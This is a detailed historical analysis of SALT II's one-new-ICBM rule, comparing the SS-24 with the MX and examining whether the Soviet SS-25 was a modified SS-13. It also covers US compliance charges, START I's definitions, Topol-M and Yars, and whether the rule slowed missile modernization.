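Timbie called the two missiles "roughly comparable," but he thought the SS-24 would be worse at destroying hardened targets because it was less accurate and had smaller reentry vehicles.

| | SS-24 | MX |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-weight | about 230,000 pounds | about 195,000 pounds |
| Largest diameter | 94 inches | 92 inches |
| Throw-weight | about 8,900 pounds | about 8,700 pounds |
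| Reentry vehicles | 10 | 10 |
| Basing | silos and trains | silos |
| Start of full-scale development | June 1976 | June 1979 |
| First flight | October 1982 | June 1983 |
| First deployment | October 1987 | December 1986 |
| Number deployed | about 90 | 50 |

The SS-24 weighed 18 percent more than the MX but had only about 3 percent more throw-weight. Soviet engineers had not fully overcome the heavy engines and weak propellants that the chief designers had complained about in 1977. They also took five years from first flight to deployment, compared with three and a half for the Americans, partly because they redesigned the missile along the way.

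At 230,000 pounds, the SS-24 was about 20 percent heavier than the 192,000 pounds the Pentagon treated as the limit for a light ICBM. The actual limit was the launch weight of the SS-19, which the Americans had to estimate. After the Cold War, Russian engineers built a space rocket from the SS-19's two main stages and a small upper stage. According to Missilery.info, the rocket weighed 107 tonnes, or about 236,000 pounds, without its payload. The SS-19 was therefore probably much heavier than 192,000 pounds, and the SS-24 could well have been legal.

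The treaty set the same weight ceiling for both countries, but only the Soviet Union knew its exact value. If American designers held the MX to 192,000 pounds because of the treaty, they left a good deal of the permitted weight unused.

### Upgrading the missiles that already existed

While Yuzhnoye struggled with the SS-24, the Soviet Union rebuilt most of its ICBM force with improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Designers began work on all three in 1976, and Podvig writes that flight tests began in October 1977, about a year and a half before the treaty's cutoff of 1 May 1979.

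The record is clearest for the SS-18. RussianSpaceWeb's *R-36M UTTKh (R-36MU) ICBM* lists fifteen launches of the improved version by the cutoff, two of which failed. The last two launches were on 25 and 26 April 1979, but the missile had already flown thirteen times, so Moscow did not need them to establish it as an existing type. RussianSpaceWeb's *MR-UR-100 missile* also dates the improved SS-17's tests to 1977–1979.

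The sources disagree about when flight tests of the improved SS-19 began. The Federation of American Scientists' *UR-100N / SS-19 STILLETO* puts the tests between June and October 1979, after the cutoff. Podvig's date is more convincing, because the missile began entering service on 5 November 1979 and four months would have been a very short time for testing. The June-to-October dates may cover only the last part of the tests. If the missile did first fly in June, it would have had to stay within five percent of the original SS-19, which should not have been difficult. According to Podvig, the three upgrades mostly changed the bus and guidance system and left the missile frames almost untouched. Crews could upgrade some missiles in their silos by replacing the front section.

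The table gives Podvig's archival figures for the standard versions with MIRVs. The last row combines yield and miss distance using the standard approximation for attacks on silos.

| | SS-17 | SS-18 | SS-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original warheads | 4 of 0.4 megatons | 8 of 0.4 or 1 megaton, or 10 of 0.4 | 6 of 0.4 megatons |
| Improved warheads | 4 of 0.5 megatons | 10 of 0.5 megatons | 6 of 0.4 megatons |
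| Original miss distance | 700 meters | 700 meters | 650 meters |
| Improved miss distance | 350–430 meters | 370 meters | 350–430 meters |
| Gain per warhead against silos | 3.1 to 4.6 times | 4.2 times, compared with the 0.4-megaton warhead | 2.3 to 3.4 times |

Of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, only the SS-18 gained warheads. This was legal because it had flown with ten warheads before the cutoff, and a few SS-18s had carried ten since 1976. By 1984, improved versions of the three missiles had replaced all but 30 of the older ones.

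The treaty may have stopped a much larger increase in warheads per missile. Podvig found that Soviet planners had considered putting as many as 38 warheads on the improved SS-18 and 18 on the improved SS-19. He calls the limit on warheads a success for arms control but adds that the planners may have realized such missiles were impractical. They also considered 19 guided warheads for a missile of the SS-18's class. Moscow flight-tested a guided warhead from 1978 to 1980 but shelved it. SALT II would have allowed guided warheads, though not 19 on one missile.

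Because the allowance covered only light ICBMs, the SS-18's successor had to be another modification of the SS-18. Yuzhnoye began work on it in 1983. The new version first flew in 1986, the year Reagan ended the American commitment to SALT II, and entered service in 1988. It still carried ten warheads, but the yield of each increased to 0.8 megatons and the miss distance fell to 220 meters. By the standard approximation, each warhead was nearly four times as effective against a silo as one on the previous version, and about sixteen times as effective as the original 0.4-megaton warhead.

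This made the modified SS-18 a better weapon against silos than the new SS-24. Podvig gives both missiles ten warheads and the same accuracy in their silo versions, but the SS-18's warheads had twice the yield. The SS-24's main advantage was that it could travel by train, which the much larger SS-18 could not. But the Soviet Union put more than half of its SS-24s in silos, where they replaced SS-19s and offered more warheads, better accuracy and the ability to launch through the effects of nearby nuclear explosions.

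## Was the SS-25 a modified SS-13 or a second new ICBM?

The SS-25 was very probably a second new ICBM by SALT II's definition. The treaty allowed a modified missile's throw-weight to differ from the original's by no more than five percent. The SS-25 was supposedly a version of the SS-13, but it had about two-thirds more throw-weight, according to figures the Soviet Union declared for START I, the 1991 treaty that cut U.S. and Soviet nuclear forces. The United States suspected a violation soon after the SS-25 flew in 1983, but its data on the SS-13 were too poor to prove it.

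### A missile on a truck

The Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology, the bureau that specialized in mobile missiles, designed the SS-25, or Topol. According to missilery.info's *Intercontinental ballistic missile Topol (RS-12M)*, the institute began work in 1975 and received a formal government order on 19 July 1977. American ICBMs were becoming more accurate, so the designers relied on mobility rather than a hardened silo to protect the missile.

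The SS-25 had three solid-fuel stages and a single 550-kiloton warhead, and it traveled in a sealed canister on a seven-axle truck. To fire, the crew steadied the truck on jacks and raised the canister upright, and a powder charge pushed the missile out. The crew could also fire through the sliding roof of a garage. Either way, the missile launched about two minutes after the order.

The sources disagree about when the missile first flew, but 8 February 1983 has the best support. *Charges of Treaty Violations*, a 1984 Federation of American Scientists newsletter prepared by John Pike and Jonathan Rich, gives that date. Timbie gives February 1983, as does Sokov in *Modernization Of Strategic Nuclear Weapons In Russia*. Missilery.info gives both 8 February and 23 December 1983. The December date may mark the first flight of a pilot batch that the factory finished that autumn. The Federation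 of American Scientists' *RT-2PM* lists a failed flight on 27 October 1982, but this could be confusion with the SS-24, which first flew from the same test site a day earlier.

The first three SS-25 launches used converted SS-13 silos, and the first regiment went on duty in July 1985 at Yoshkar-Ola, a former SS-13 base. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had deployed 288 SS-25s. It had deployed only 60 SS-13s, but SALT II let a modified missile outnumber the original as long as total launchers stayed under the ceilings.

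Moscow did not explain the SS-25's status when the missile first flew, but when Washington asked, Moscow said it was a modernized SS-13. The SS-13 was the only missile it could have named as the original. A permitted modification had to match an ICBM that had flown by 1 May 1979, and the Soviet Union had flown only two small three-stage solid-propellant ICBMs by then, the SS-13 and the SS-16. It had promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

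The SS-25 was nevertheless more closely related to the SS-16 than to the SS-13. The same institute designed the SS-16 and the SS-25, and the Federation of American Scientists traces the SS-25 to the SS-16 and the shorter-range SS-20. In February 1985 the White House ordered a study of whether the SS-25 also violated the ban on the SS-16.

### How different were the two missiles?

The table compares the missiles on SALT II's six measures. Differences of more than five percent are in bold.

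| Measure | American position in the 1980s | Soviet position in the 1980s | SS-13, later figures | SS-25, later figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | no dispute | same | three | three | none |
| Propellant type | no dispute that both were solid | same | solid | solid | none |
| Length | different, no figures given | within 5 percent | about 21 meters | 21.5 meters | about +2 percent |
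| Largest diameter | different, no figures given | within 5 percent | 1.84 meters | 1.80 meters | −2 percent |
| Launch-weight | no public figure | within 5 percent | about 51 tonnes | 45.1 tonnes | **−12 percent** |
| Throw-weight | SS-25 **50 percent** greater | within 5 percent | 600 kilograms | 1,000 kilograms | **+67 percent** |

The two throw-weights in the later columns come from the Soviet Union's START declarations. The SS-13's length, diameter and launch weight are the values usually published since the Cold War and are less certain. The American throw-weight claim comes from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as reported in the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

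For the SS-25 to qualify as a modified SS-13, the older missile would have needed a throw-weight of at least 952 kilograms. START measured throw-weight by its own rules, so the declared figures might not match SALT II's definition. But the SS-25 would qualify only if SALT II's method added more than 350 kilograms to the SS-13's figure and nothing to the SS-25's.

The SS-25's lower launch-weight would have been a second problem. SALT II allowed a large drop in weight only when a missile carried fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids than before, and the SS-13 and SS-25 each carried one reentry vehicle.

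Throw-weight rose from about 1.2 percent of launch-weight on the SS-13 to 2.2 percent on the SS-25 because the SS-25's technology was some fifteen years newer. According to missilery.info, its designers used denser and more energetic solid fuel and made the casings of the upper stages from wound plastic fiber. SALT II allowed better fuel and lighter casings but limited their effect on throw-weight.

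The weights may also explain why the Soviet delegation, after accepting the five percent rule, suddenly proposed that it apply only to increases. According to the Federation's newsletter, American analysts suspected that Moscow wanted to build a smaller missile and call it a modification. The change would have permitted the SS-25's lower launch-weight, but not its higher throw-weight.

### What the United States charged

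In early 1983, American officials were saying privately that the SS-25 was substantially different from the SS-13, but they were not ready to accuse Moscow publicly. After a review that March, Reagan said it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a treaty violation. The administration raised the issue in the Standing Consultative Commission and, in May, with Ambassador Dobrynin.

The formal charges came in three reports to Congress. The White House (1984) published the first report's findings in a fact sheet. The second and third reports match two classified directives that Reagan signed in 1985, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) in February and another with the same title in December.

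| Charge | January 1984 | February 1985 | December 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second new type | "probable violation," on "somewhat ambiguous" evidence | violation, on "convincing evidence" from two years of tests | violation through testing and again through deployment |
| Reentry vehicle under half of throw-weight | violation if the SS-25 was not a new type, on data from one test | reaffirmed | reaffirmed |
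| Encrypted telemetry | violation | reaffirmed | reaffirmed |
| Hiding which launcher a missile belonged to | | | violation |

All of these were charges of breaking a political commitment. The administration held that both countries' legal duty not to defeat the purpose of the signed treaty ended in 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The SS-25 first flew two years later, in 1983.

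The first two charges were alternatives because SALT II's minimum weight for a single reentry vehicle applied only to existing types. If the SS-25 was new, it broke the limit of one new type. If it was a modified SS-13, its reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of its throw-weight, and the administration thought it fell short. Earlier reports had put the share at 40 to 50 percent, or 400 to 500 kilograms on a missile with 1,000 kilograms of throw-weight.

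The Federation's analysts saw little risk that the Soviet Union would add warheads to the missile, because even if the existing warhead made up only 40 percent of the throw-weight, there would be room for at most one more. That was true of warheads as heavy as the SS-25's, but lighter ones would take less room. The Federation later reported that the Soviet Union tested the missile at least once with four warheads but never developed that version further.

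Of the charges they made in 1984, American officials were most confident about encryption, though it rested on the vaguest rule. According to the Washington Post, a test missile usually sent its data over 40 to 60 channels. The Soviet Union had encoded some of them since the mid-1970s and reportedly encoded many more from about 1981. American officials said encryption was most extensive on the SS-25. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, which argued for a tough line on Soviet compliance, put the encrypted share of the missile's test data at more than 90 percent.

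American officials conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call." If the 90 percent figure is roughly right, it is hard to see how the United States could have measured the missile's throw-weight from the rest. Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator of SALT II, suspected that the Soviets had encrypted more because the United States had said it would not ratify the treaty.

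The December 1985 report added the charge about launchers. Reagan said the concealment made it harder to know whether a type of missile complied with SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. The unclassified findings don't describe what the Soviets did. Firing the first test missiles from SS-13 silos may have been part of the concealment, since an observer who sees a missile launched from a silo has no reason to connect it with a truck.

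Some American officials thought the December report overstated its case. One called it a "political document" that did not give a balanced picture, according to The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985). He meant the whole report, which also covered radars, bombers, chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

### How the Soviet Union replied

The Soviets argued that the United States had miscalculated the SS-13's payload and therefore exaggerated the difference between it and the SS-25. The SS-13 had flown in the 1960s, when surveillance was worse. In June 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, added that the United States had also overestimated the SS-25's throw-weight.

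Together, these two errors could in principle have explained the American result. If the true difference was five percent, overestimating the SS-25 by 20 percent and underestimating the SS-13 by 16 percent would have made it look like 50 percent. Errors of that size were possible with such poor data, but Moscow never supplied figures to show that they had happened.

It also didn't publicly explain what the Americans had left out of the SS-13's payload. They may have left out the guidance equipment. SALT II counted a device for aiming reentry vehicles as part of throw-weight, but the SS-13 had no bus, so some of the equipment that a newer missile would carry on its bus was probably attached to the last stage. Counting that equipment would raise the SS-13's throw-weight and bring it closer to the SS-25's.

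The Soviets said that the SS-25's real reentry vehicle met the minimum weight because it made up more than half of the throw-weight. They implied that the missile had flown with a lighter instrument package in its place. The Federation thought the United States had seen too few flights to rule this out.

The Soviets could instead have argued that the SS-25 fell under SALT II's looser minimum for single-warhead missiles without an aiming device, such as the SS-13. The SS-25 would easily have met that minimum, but it had a bus, which made the argument doubtful, and Moscow did not use it.

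In public the Soviet government mostly issued flat denials. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced in October 1985 that the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25 and called this an "unquestionable violation," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* reports that Vladimir Lomeiko of the Foreign Ministry replied that no deployment had taken place "that could be considered a breach of SALT II." He was careful not to deny all deployment. According to Weinberger, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 of the missiles by June 1986.

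### What independent analysts thought

Pike and Rich concluded in 1984 that the United States had not shown even a probable violation. They wrote that the SS-25 might break the spirit of the treaty, but that Washington had to show it differed from the SS-13 by more than five percent. U.S. officials admitted they knew too little about the SS-13 to do so. Pike and Rich thought the Soviets had probably planned during the SALT II negotiations to use the old missile as a loophole.

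Most Carter administration officials had expected the treaty to make Moscow choose between a single-warhead successor to the SS-11 and a missile like the MX. Pike and Rich blamed American drafting for the treaty's failure to force that choice. The United States had banned the SS-16 by name, and it could also have listed the missiles that the Soviet Union was allowed to modernize.

Some analysts at the time proposed a stranger defense, that the SS-25 was a version of the SS-24. A new type's length, diameter and weights could change until its baseline was set, so a country might flight-test two very different solid-propellant missiles and call both its one new type. Pike and Rich rejected this because Moscow itself called the SS-25 an SS-13. The defense would also have failed once the Soviet Union deployed both missiles, because the SS-24 weighed more than twice as much as the SS-25.

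Pike and Rich also doubted that the missile was dangerous and pointed out that the Scowcroft Commission had favored missiles of the same kind. This is a good argument for tolerating the SS-25, but it is irrelevant to whether the missile was new.

Their legal conclusion was reasonable on the evidence of early 1984, but the START declarations have since supported the administration. Later writers generally treat the SS-25 as a new missile. Sokov counts it and the SS-24 as the two new types of ICBM the Soviet Union deployed in the 1980s, although he uses "new" in its ordinary sense rather than applying SALT II's tests.

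### Why the dispute stayed open

SALT II set the date of the baseline but did not specify its values. The United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight, and later tests of the SS-25 could not provide the missing data. When the White House reported "convincing evidence" in 1985, it cited two years of SS-25 flights but did not say whether it had learned anything more about the SS-13.

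Data on the new missile were also limited at first. By March 1984 the missile had flown only four or five times, its telemetry was heavily encrypted, and the American surveillance ships near the impact area were reportedly out of action for at least one of the flights.

The Soviet Union still had SS-13s in service and could have ended the argument by publishing the missile's weights and flying one with open telemetry. But SALT II did not require this, and the Soviet government treated such figures as secret. The United States could not publish its full evidence without revealing how well it could intercept Soviet signals.

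The two sides could only exchange these arguments in the Standing Consultative Commission. In his 1987 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, Reagan said that Moscow had not corrected a single SALT II violation after three years of American complaints. By then he had ended the American commitment to the treaty.

### How START I changed the definition

In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited warheads and total throw-weight instead of allowing each country one new type of ICBM. Each country could build as many new types as it liked within those limits, with a few restrictions, including that no more than two types could have a front section of "fundamentally new design."

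The treaty still needed a definition of a new type because it counted warheads by type. Each existing type had a fixed number of warheads, which a country could not raise. The treaty counted a new type as carrying at least as many reentry vehicles as it had ever flown with.

A second rule covered missiles that might later carry more warheads. The number counted was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A new missile with 1,200 kilograms of throw-weight and a single reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms would count as having four warheads (480 ÷ 100 = 4.8). SALT II had banned unusually light reentry vehicles on existing single-warhead missiles. START allowed them but counted extra warheads for the unused throw-weight.

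The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* gives six ways in which a missile could qualify as new:

- a different number of stages
- a different type of propellant in any stage
- a launch-weight that differs by 10 percent or more
- a length, measured without the front section or on the first stage alone, that differs by 10 percent or more
- a first-stage diameter that differs by 5 percent or more
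- a throw-weight at least 21 percent greater, if the length of the first stage also differs by 5 percent or more

So throw-weight, the measure at the center of the SS-25 dispute, could no longer make a missile new by itself. This helped inspectors, who could measure the length of a stage directly but still had to calculate throw-weight. It also made new missiles easier to disguise, because a country could raise throw-weight by half without declaring a new type if it kept the first stage nearly the same length.

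START also defined what counted as payload. It included whatever separated from the final stage after that stage came within 1,000 meters per second of its final speed or first released something, whichever came earlier. The two sides no longer had to argue about which equipment on an old missile served to aim its reentry vehicle.

### How each side could check

The governments exchanged the technical characteristics of their missiles before signing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. For each type, they listed the missile's length, diameter and weight and the dimensions of its stages and canister. This gave both sides a written baseline, though it was weaker on weight than on size because the launch-weights were calculated figures for reference.

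In the 1980s, American analysts saw the SS-25 mostly as a canister on a truck. The State Department's *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* later required a country with a new type or variant of missile to show inspectors the assembled missile outside its canister, along with a separate first stage and the canister itself.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20, and the United States worried that an SS-25 canister might hold one. The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors use special equipment to measure the neutrons coming through the canister wall. The three warheads of an SS-20 gave off a different pattern from the single warhead of an SS-25, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart.

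START required the exchange of telemetry from flight tests and restricted several ways of withholding it, including encryption, jamming and "encapsulation," in which a missile records its data on board instead of broadcasting them. According to a list of agreements published by the Defense Department, the two sides had to settle how to provide the tapes, the data needed to interpret them and even the equipment to play them.

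A country could flight-test a new missile up to 20 times as a prototype before it had to deploy the missile or give it up. Sokov writes that the country had to declare the missile's throw-weight after seven tests. Disputes still went to a joint commission that could act only by agreement, but its members now had measurements to discuss.

### The SS-25 under the START tests

The table applies START's definition to the SS-25, with the SS-13 as the older missile, and then to the Topol-M, which Russia developed in the 1990s to replace the SS-25. Podvig reproduces the declared figures for the SS-25 and Topol-M in *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007).

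| START test | Threshold | SS-25 compared with SS-13 | Topol-M compared with SS-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | any change | same | same |
| Propellant type | any change | same | same |
| Launch-weight | 10 percent | **−12 percent** | +4.7 percent |
| Length without front section | 10 percent | uncertain | −3.2 percent |
| First-stage diameter | 5 percent | −2 percent | +3.3 percent |
| Throw-weight | +21 percent, with a 5 percent change in first-stage length | +67 percent, stage length uncertain | +20 percent, with a 6.8 percent change |
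| Result | | new type, if the SS-13 weighed 51 tonnes | variant of an existing type |

The SS-25 narrowly qualifies as new on launch-weight. If the SS-13 had weighed 50 tonnes instead of 51, the difference would have been just under the required ten percent. The result would then depend on the first stage, because the SS-25's increase in throw-weight, though three times the START threshold, counts only if the two missiles' first stages differed in length by at least five percent.

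The question had no practical importance in 1991, because the State Department's *START Treaty* lists the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types. The Soviet Union signed that list, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that one missile was a version of the other. By signing, it did not admit that the claim was false, since START had its own definition and SALT II was no longer in effect.

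### Topol-M and Yars

The Topol-M stayed below every threshold for a new type, so Russia could declare it a variant of the SS-25. Its throw-weight was 20 percent higher, one percentage point below the threshold. Podvig says the negotiators designed the definition so that the Topol-M, which was not a variant, could "pretend" to be one. Under SALT II, a missile with the same increase in throw-weight would have counted as a new type.

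Russia wanted to put several warheads on the Topol-M, but as a variant of the SS-25 the missile counted as having one, and START did not let a country raise the number for an existing type. Russia therefore presented the multiple-warhead version, the RS-24 or Yars, as a new missile when it first flew in May 2007. Moscow had done the opposite in the 1980s, when it called the largely new SS-25 a modified SS-13 to stay within SALT II.

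Podvig saw one realistic way to justify this, which was to compare Yars with the original SS-25. The first stage already differed by more than five percent, and Yars needed a throw-weight of just over 1,210 kilograms, less than one percent more than the Topol-M's. Compared with the Topol-M, Yars was probably a violation, because the two missiles appeared to be the same size.

Later estimates leave the matter unresolved. CSIS's *RS-24 Yars (SS-27 Mod 2)* gives a launch-weight of 49.6 tonnes and a payload of 1,200 kilograms, both slightly too low for Yars to count as new compared with the SS-25. The first-stage diameter it lists, 2 meters, would be enough on its own, but that may be the diameter of Yars's canister, since the SS-25's canister was also 2 meters wide.

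Russia could avoid declaring a throw-weight by treating Yars as a prototype, and Washington apparently decided not to challenge this. START I expired in December 2009, and Yars entered service about two months later.

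## Did the allowance slow missile modernization?

The allowance probably did not slow missile modernization much in either country. SALT II expired at the end of 1985, a year before the United States deployed the MX and almost two years before the Soviet Union deployed the SS-24. The Soviet Union also built a second new missile, the SS-25, by calling it a modification, and the United States had no second ICBM ready to fly until 1989. Other parts of the treaty, such as the limits on reentry vehicles and the ban on the SS-16, may have had more effect, but their influence is hard to separate from that of cost, engineering trouble and American politics.

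"Slowing modernization" could mean several things:

- A country flew or deployed fewer new types of ICBM than it otherwise would have.
- It deployed its new missiles later.
- It deployed less capable missiles.
- It spent money on other weapons that it would otherwise have spent on new ICBMs.

Judging any of these requires estimating what each country would have built without the rule. American officials published such estimates in 1979, and the Soviet archives contain some of the plans those officials were trying to estimate. What both countries did after the United States stopped observing the treaty in 1986 is also useful evidence.

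### What officials and critics expected in 1979

The Carter administration told the Senate that Soviet forces would grow much faster without the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), a collection of quotations from both sides of the debate, includes Vance's testimony from that July. Judging by past experience, he expected the Soviet Union to acquire "several entirely new types" of ICBM by 1985 without the treaty and one with it. George Seignious, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated that the Soviet Union could have more than 1,100 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs by 1985 without the treaty's limit of 820.

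The administration expected almost no effect on American programs. Brown testified that the United States could develop, test and deploy the MX, Trident and cruise missiles on the schedule already planned. The only change he mentioned was adding distinguishing features to cruise missiles and their aircraft so that the Soviet Union could count them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also doubted that the treaty would slow Moscow. In a 1979 memorandum to Brown, they wrote that the Soviets could continue "most of their strategic programs" and would gain many more reentry vehicles, with better accuracy. They also wanted a tighter rule on new types, "so there truly would be only one new type." The SS-25 later showed that this concern was justified. The chiefs asked Brown to forward the memorandum to Carter, but Brown apparently decided not to, according to a White House staff member.

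In *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Jones)*, Jones had already passed on an intelligence forecast that Soviet strength would grow relative to American strength even under the limits then being negotiated. The chiefs nevertheless publicly gave the treaty a qualified endorsement. Jones told senators that the risks were acceptable, although "none of us is totally at ease" with every provision, according to The Michigan Daily's *Military chiefs not completely satisfied with treaty* (1979). In *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards*, the chiefs argued that the danger came from American inaction rather than any specific limit.

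Conservative critics thought the limits were too loose to matter. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator who led much of the opposition, said the two sides had mostly traded "marginal adjustments" to programs they already had. John Lehman, a defense consultant who later became Reagan's Navy secretary, argued that Moscow was already spending about as much as it could. He estimated that without the treaty, Moscow would probably have no more than 900 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs. The main difference, he said, would be 200 or 300 old missiles that it would have scrapped under the treaty.

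Some supporters of the treaty agreed with part of this. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, testified in favor of SALT II, but according to the federation's *Foreign Relations Committee Urged to Shrink SALT II* (1979), he called it another example of arms control that restricted weapons "only too late," once the features it limited had stopped growing anyway.

The limits were likely to be loose. *Reflections the SALT Process* includes a judgment from the period that Moscow would reject any proposal that took away its right to modernize its ICBMs. Each side had accepted the one-new-type allowance only once it was clear that its own missile would be permitted, so the rule was unlikely to stop either missile.

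The table compares the 1979 estimates for 1985 with what happened. The last column uses Podvig's archival figures for launchers.

| Soviet forces at the end of 1985 | Treaty limit | Administration's estimate without the treaty | Lehman's estimate without the treaty | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New types of ICBM | one | several | none given | two flight-tested, one of them deployed |
| Launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 | more than 1,100 | no more than about 900 | 818 |

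The Soviet total of 818 launchers, just under the limit of 820, does not prove that the ceiling worked. Soviet planners had wanted 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads since the early 1970s, before the two sides agreed on the ceiling. Podvig's launcher and warhead figures imply about 6,450 ICBM warheads in 1984, counting each of the three warheads on the later SS-11s. The Soviet Union therefore reached its own target and the treaty's limit at about the same time. It may have stopped because of the treaty, or its negotiators may have accepted a limit that already fit its plans.

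### Did either side build fewer new types?

The Soviet Union began developing four new ICBMs in 1969 and 1970 (the SS-16, SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19), but only two in 1976 and 1977 (the SS-24 and SS-25). This decline came before Vance and Gromyko agreed in 1978 to limit each side to one new type. The Soviet Union also spent those years upgrading the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, which had only just entered service and did not need replacing.

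If the allowance prevented any missile, it was most likely the SS-19 successor that Moscow planned in 1980 and later dropped. But the timing weakens this explanation. The SS-24 and SS-25 each took five to seven years from government order to first flight, so a missile ordered in 1980 would probably have flown in 1985 at the earliest, when the treaty was about to expire. The allowance could have stopped it only if Soviet planners expected the two countries to extend the limits. They may have expected this, but no known document shows it.

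The Soviet Union kept designing new types anyway. Podvig lists a small single-warhead missile called the Kurier, which it began developing in 1983 and canceled in 1991. SALT II did not prohibit design work, so work on the Kurier could proceed until the missile was ready for flight tests.

Because the Soviet Union called the SS-25 a modification of the SS-13, the missile could carry only one reentry vehicle. The National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986), an assessment by the American intelligence agencies, predicted that if Moscow chose to expand beyond the SALT II limits, it would probably replace some or all SS-25s with a similar missile carrying MIRVs. The rule may therefore have kept a few hundred warheads off Soviet truck-mounted missiles. But the Soviet Union did not deploy such a missile after 1986 either, which suggests that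 other reasons would have been enough to prevent it.

SALT II also banned one Soviet ICBM by name, the SS-16. Podvig writes that it was the first mobile ICBM Moscow considered deploying. In the mid-1970s Soviet planners wanted about 260 of them by 1985, and the 1977 plan called for about 300. The Soviet Union promised not to produce the missile, its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device that aimed it. It could keep making the parts the SS-16 shared with the shorter-range SS-20.

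Moscow may have given up very little by accepting the ban on the SS-16. Podvig writes that the missile was not considered satisfactory, and he lists its miss distance as 1,000 meters, compared with 350 to 430 for the SS-25. But the SS-16 was still in the 1977 plan, so Moscow had not abandoned it before the later stages of the talks. Deploying it would have given the Soviet Union mobile ICBMs several years before the first SS-25s went on duty in July 1985. This is the clearest case in which SALT II may have delayed a Soviet ICBM, although any delay would have come from the specific ban, not the one-new-type allowance.

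The Reagan administration charged in 1984 that the Soviet Union had probably deployed some SS-16s anyway, at the Plesetsk test site. The Federation of American Scientists called the evidence "shaky at best." Even if the charge was true, it involved few missiles compared with the 300 planned.

While it observed SALT II, the United States flew one new ICBM, the MX, the only one it had ready. Midgetman, which the treaty would have barred, did not fly until 1989. The allowance could in principle have discouraged the Pentagon from starting a small missile earlier, alongside the MX, but no service was asking for two new ICBMs in 1979.

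### Did the new missiles arrive later?

Vance's rejected July 1978 proposal to ban deployment through 1985 is a useful test. The table gives estimates of how long that ban, or a complete ban on flight tests of new ICBMs, would have delayed each missile, counting the SS-25 as a new type.

| Missile | First flight | First deployment | Delay from a deployment ban through 1985 | Delay from a flight-test ban through 1985 |
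|---|---|---|---|---|
| MX | June 1983 | December 1986 | none | about two and a half years |
| SS-24 | October 1982 | October 1987 | none | a little over three years |
| SS-25 | February 1983 | July 1985 | about five months | nearly three years |

The deployment dates are reliable enough to judge whether the allowance delayed either missile. The rail version of the SS-24 did not fly until April 1984, and Podvig's year-by-year count shows no SS-24s in the force before 1987, although one of his tables dates the rail version to 1983. Even if both countries had kept observing the ban until November 1986, when the United States first exceeded a SALT II limit, the ban would not have delayed the MX or the SS-24.

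A ban through December 1985 could have delayed the MX by three months at most, because the Pentagon's 1979 schedule put the first deployment in October 1985 at the earliest.

A deployment ban might also have hurt the MX in Congress, where support was thin. Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, in *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1986 yearbook, describe how Congress required four separate votes in March 1985 before releasing $1.5 billion for 21 missiles. Under a ban, opponents could have argued that there was no hurry to buy a missile the country had promised not to deploy. Any resulting delay would not show up in a comparison of dates.

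A ban on flight tests would have been far more serious, because an ICBM needs years of test flights before a country can rely on it. Both programs would have lost time that they could not easily make up. The table probably overstates the delays somewhat, since engineers could have used the wait for more ground tests. But it shows why Moscow's 1978 offer of a total ban mattered more than Vance's compromise, and why Moscow benefited from not classifying the SS-25 as new. If Moscow had accepted that the missile was new and waited until January 1986 to fly it, the SS-25 would have entered service around the middle of 1988. In fact, the Soviet Union had 158 of them by the end of that year.

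The Federation of American Scientists made a similar point in 1984. It argued that such a loophole was no reason to worry, because the most Moscow could gain was "a few years advance on a second ICBM." But the treaty was to last only six and a half years, so a few years was most of the effect the limit could have had.

Some Americans wanted the two sides to withdraw the allowance. FAS proposed this to the Scowcroft Commission in 1983, and noted that Warnke once had authority to negotiate it. Senators Carl Levin and Nancy Kassebaum suggested a narrower ban, on new ICBMs with MIRVs, which would have stopped the MX and SS-24 but allowed Midgetman. By then the SS-24 had already flown and the MX was about to, so it was late to prevent flight tests.

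Most of the delay had other causes. Yuzhnoye had to redesign the SS-24 after a series of failures, and the United States spent years arguing about where to put the MX.

The CIA's record supports the view that technical trouble mattered, but it is also the best official evidence that arms control slowed some Soviet weapons. An April 1989 agency review of old forecasts, which appears in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, found that every estimate published from 1974 through 1986 had substantially exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize. In 1975, for example, analysts predicted that Moscow would replace more than 90 percent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 percent.

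The analysts had also predicted when 17 Soviet weapon systems would become operational. They were right about six, too early for ten and too late for one. The review gave three reasons for the early dates:

- American analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted.
- The Soviets had slowed some programs to stay within arms control limits.
- Some programs had serious and expensive technical problems.

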